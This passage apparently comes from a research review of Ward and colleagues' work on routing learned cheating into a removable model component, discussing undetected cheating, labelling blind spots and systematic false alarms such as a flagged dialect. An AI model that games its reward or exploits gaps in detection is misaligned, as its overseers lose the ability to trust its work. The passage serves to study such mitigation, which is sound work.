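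Most of this evidence comes from labels missing at random. Ward and colleagues also tested systematic blind spots, and routing still suppressed much of the undetected cheating that penalties and filtering left in place. They warn that routing fails if what the removable part learns from detected cases doesn't carry over to undetected ones. Their one experiment on a fixed set of texts, like a pretraining corpus, used randomly chosen labelled examples, and they acknowledge that realistic labelling errors depend on context.

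None of these methods fixes systematic false alarms, and absorption might make them worse. If a scorer regularly flags harmless posts in a dialect, the removable part learns that dialect. It may then absorb the dialect's unflagged posts too, and the trainer deletes the whole part at the end. The published experiments don't test this case, because their artificial false alarms fall on harmless text at random.
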